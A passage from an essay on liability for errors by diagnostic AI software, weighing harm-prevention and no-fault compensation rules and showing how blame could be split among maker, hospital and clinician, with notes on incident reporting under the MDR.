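Price's proposal is mainly about preventing harm, so it would still need a rule for compensation. The article on automation bias and compensation cited earlier supports a no-fault approach, which is mainly about compensation and would still need a rule for preventing harm. A country could combine the two.

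Another way to compare the proposals is to ask who could have prevented a particular error. Suppose thyroid software classifies a cancer as benign because it poorly processes images from one scanner model, and the endocrinologist accepts the result.

- If the maker knew about the problem and kept quiet, it should pay.
- If the maker warned the hospital, but the hospital went on using that scanner and told nobody, the hospital should pay.
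- If the endocrinologist knew about the warning, had time to look and missed an obvious cancer, she should share the liability.
- If nobody could reasonably have known, a negligence claim would probably fail. The patient would need a no-fault fund or a product liability law that does not require proof of carelessness.

This division gives each party a reason to do what it can do best, but it depends on records of who knew what and when. A hospital's purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to report known failures promptly and provide the logs after an incident, and it should state which losses the supplier will cover.

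Fear of liability can also keep failures hidden. Under the MDR, a manufacturer has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents, but manufacturers often depend on hospitals to notice them. If the prostate software clears the scans of several patients who turn out to have cancer, the hospital should report the cluster. But a radiologist who expects her report to become evidence against her has a reason to stay silent, and the manufacturer may then leave the same fault in place at every other hospital.
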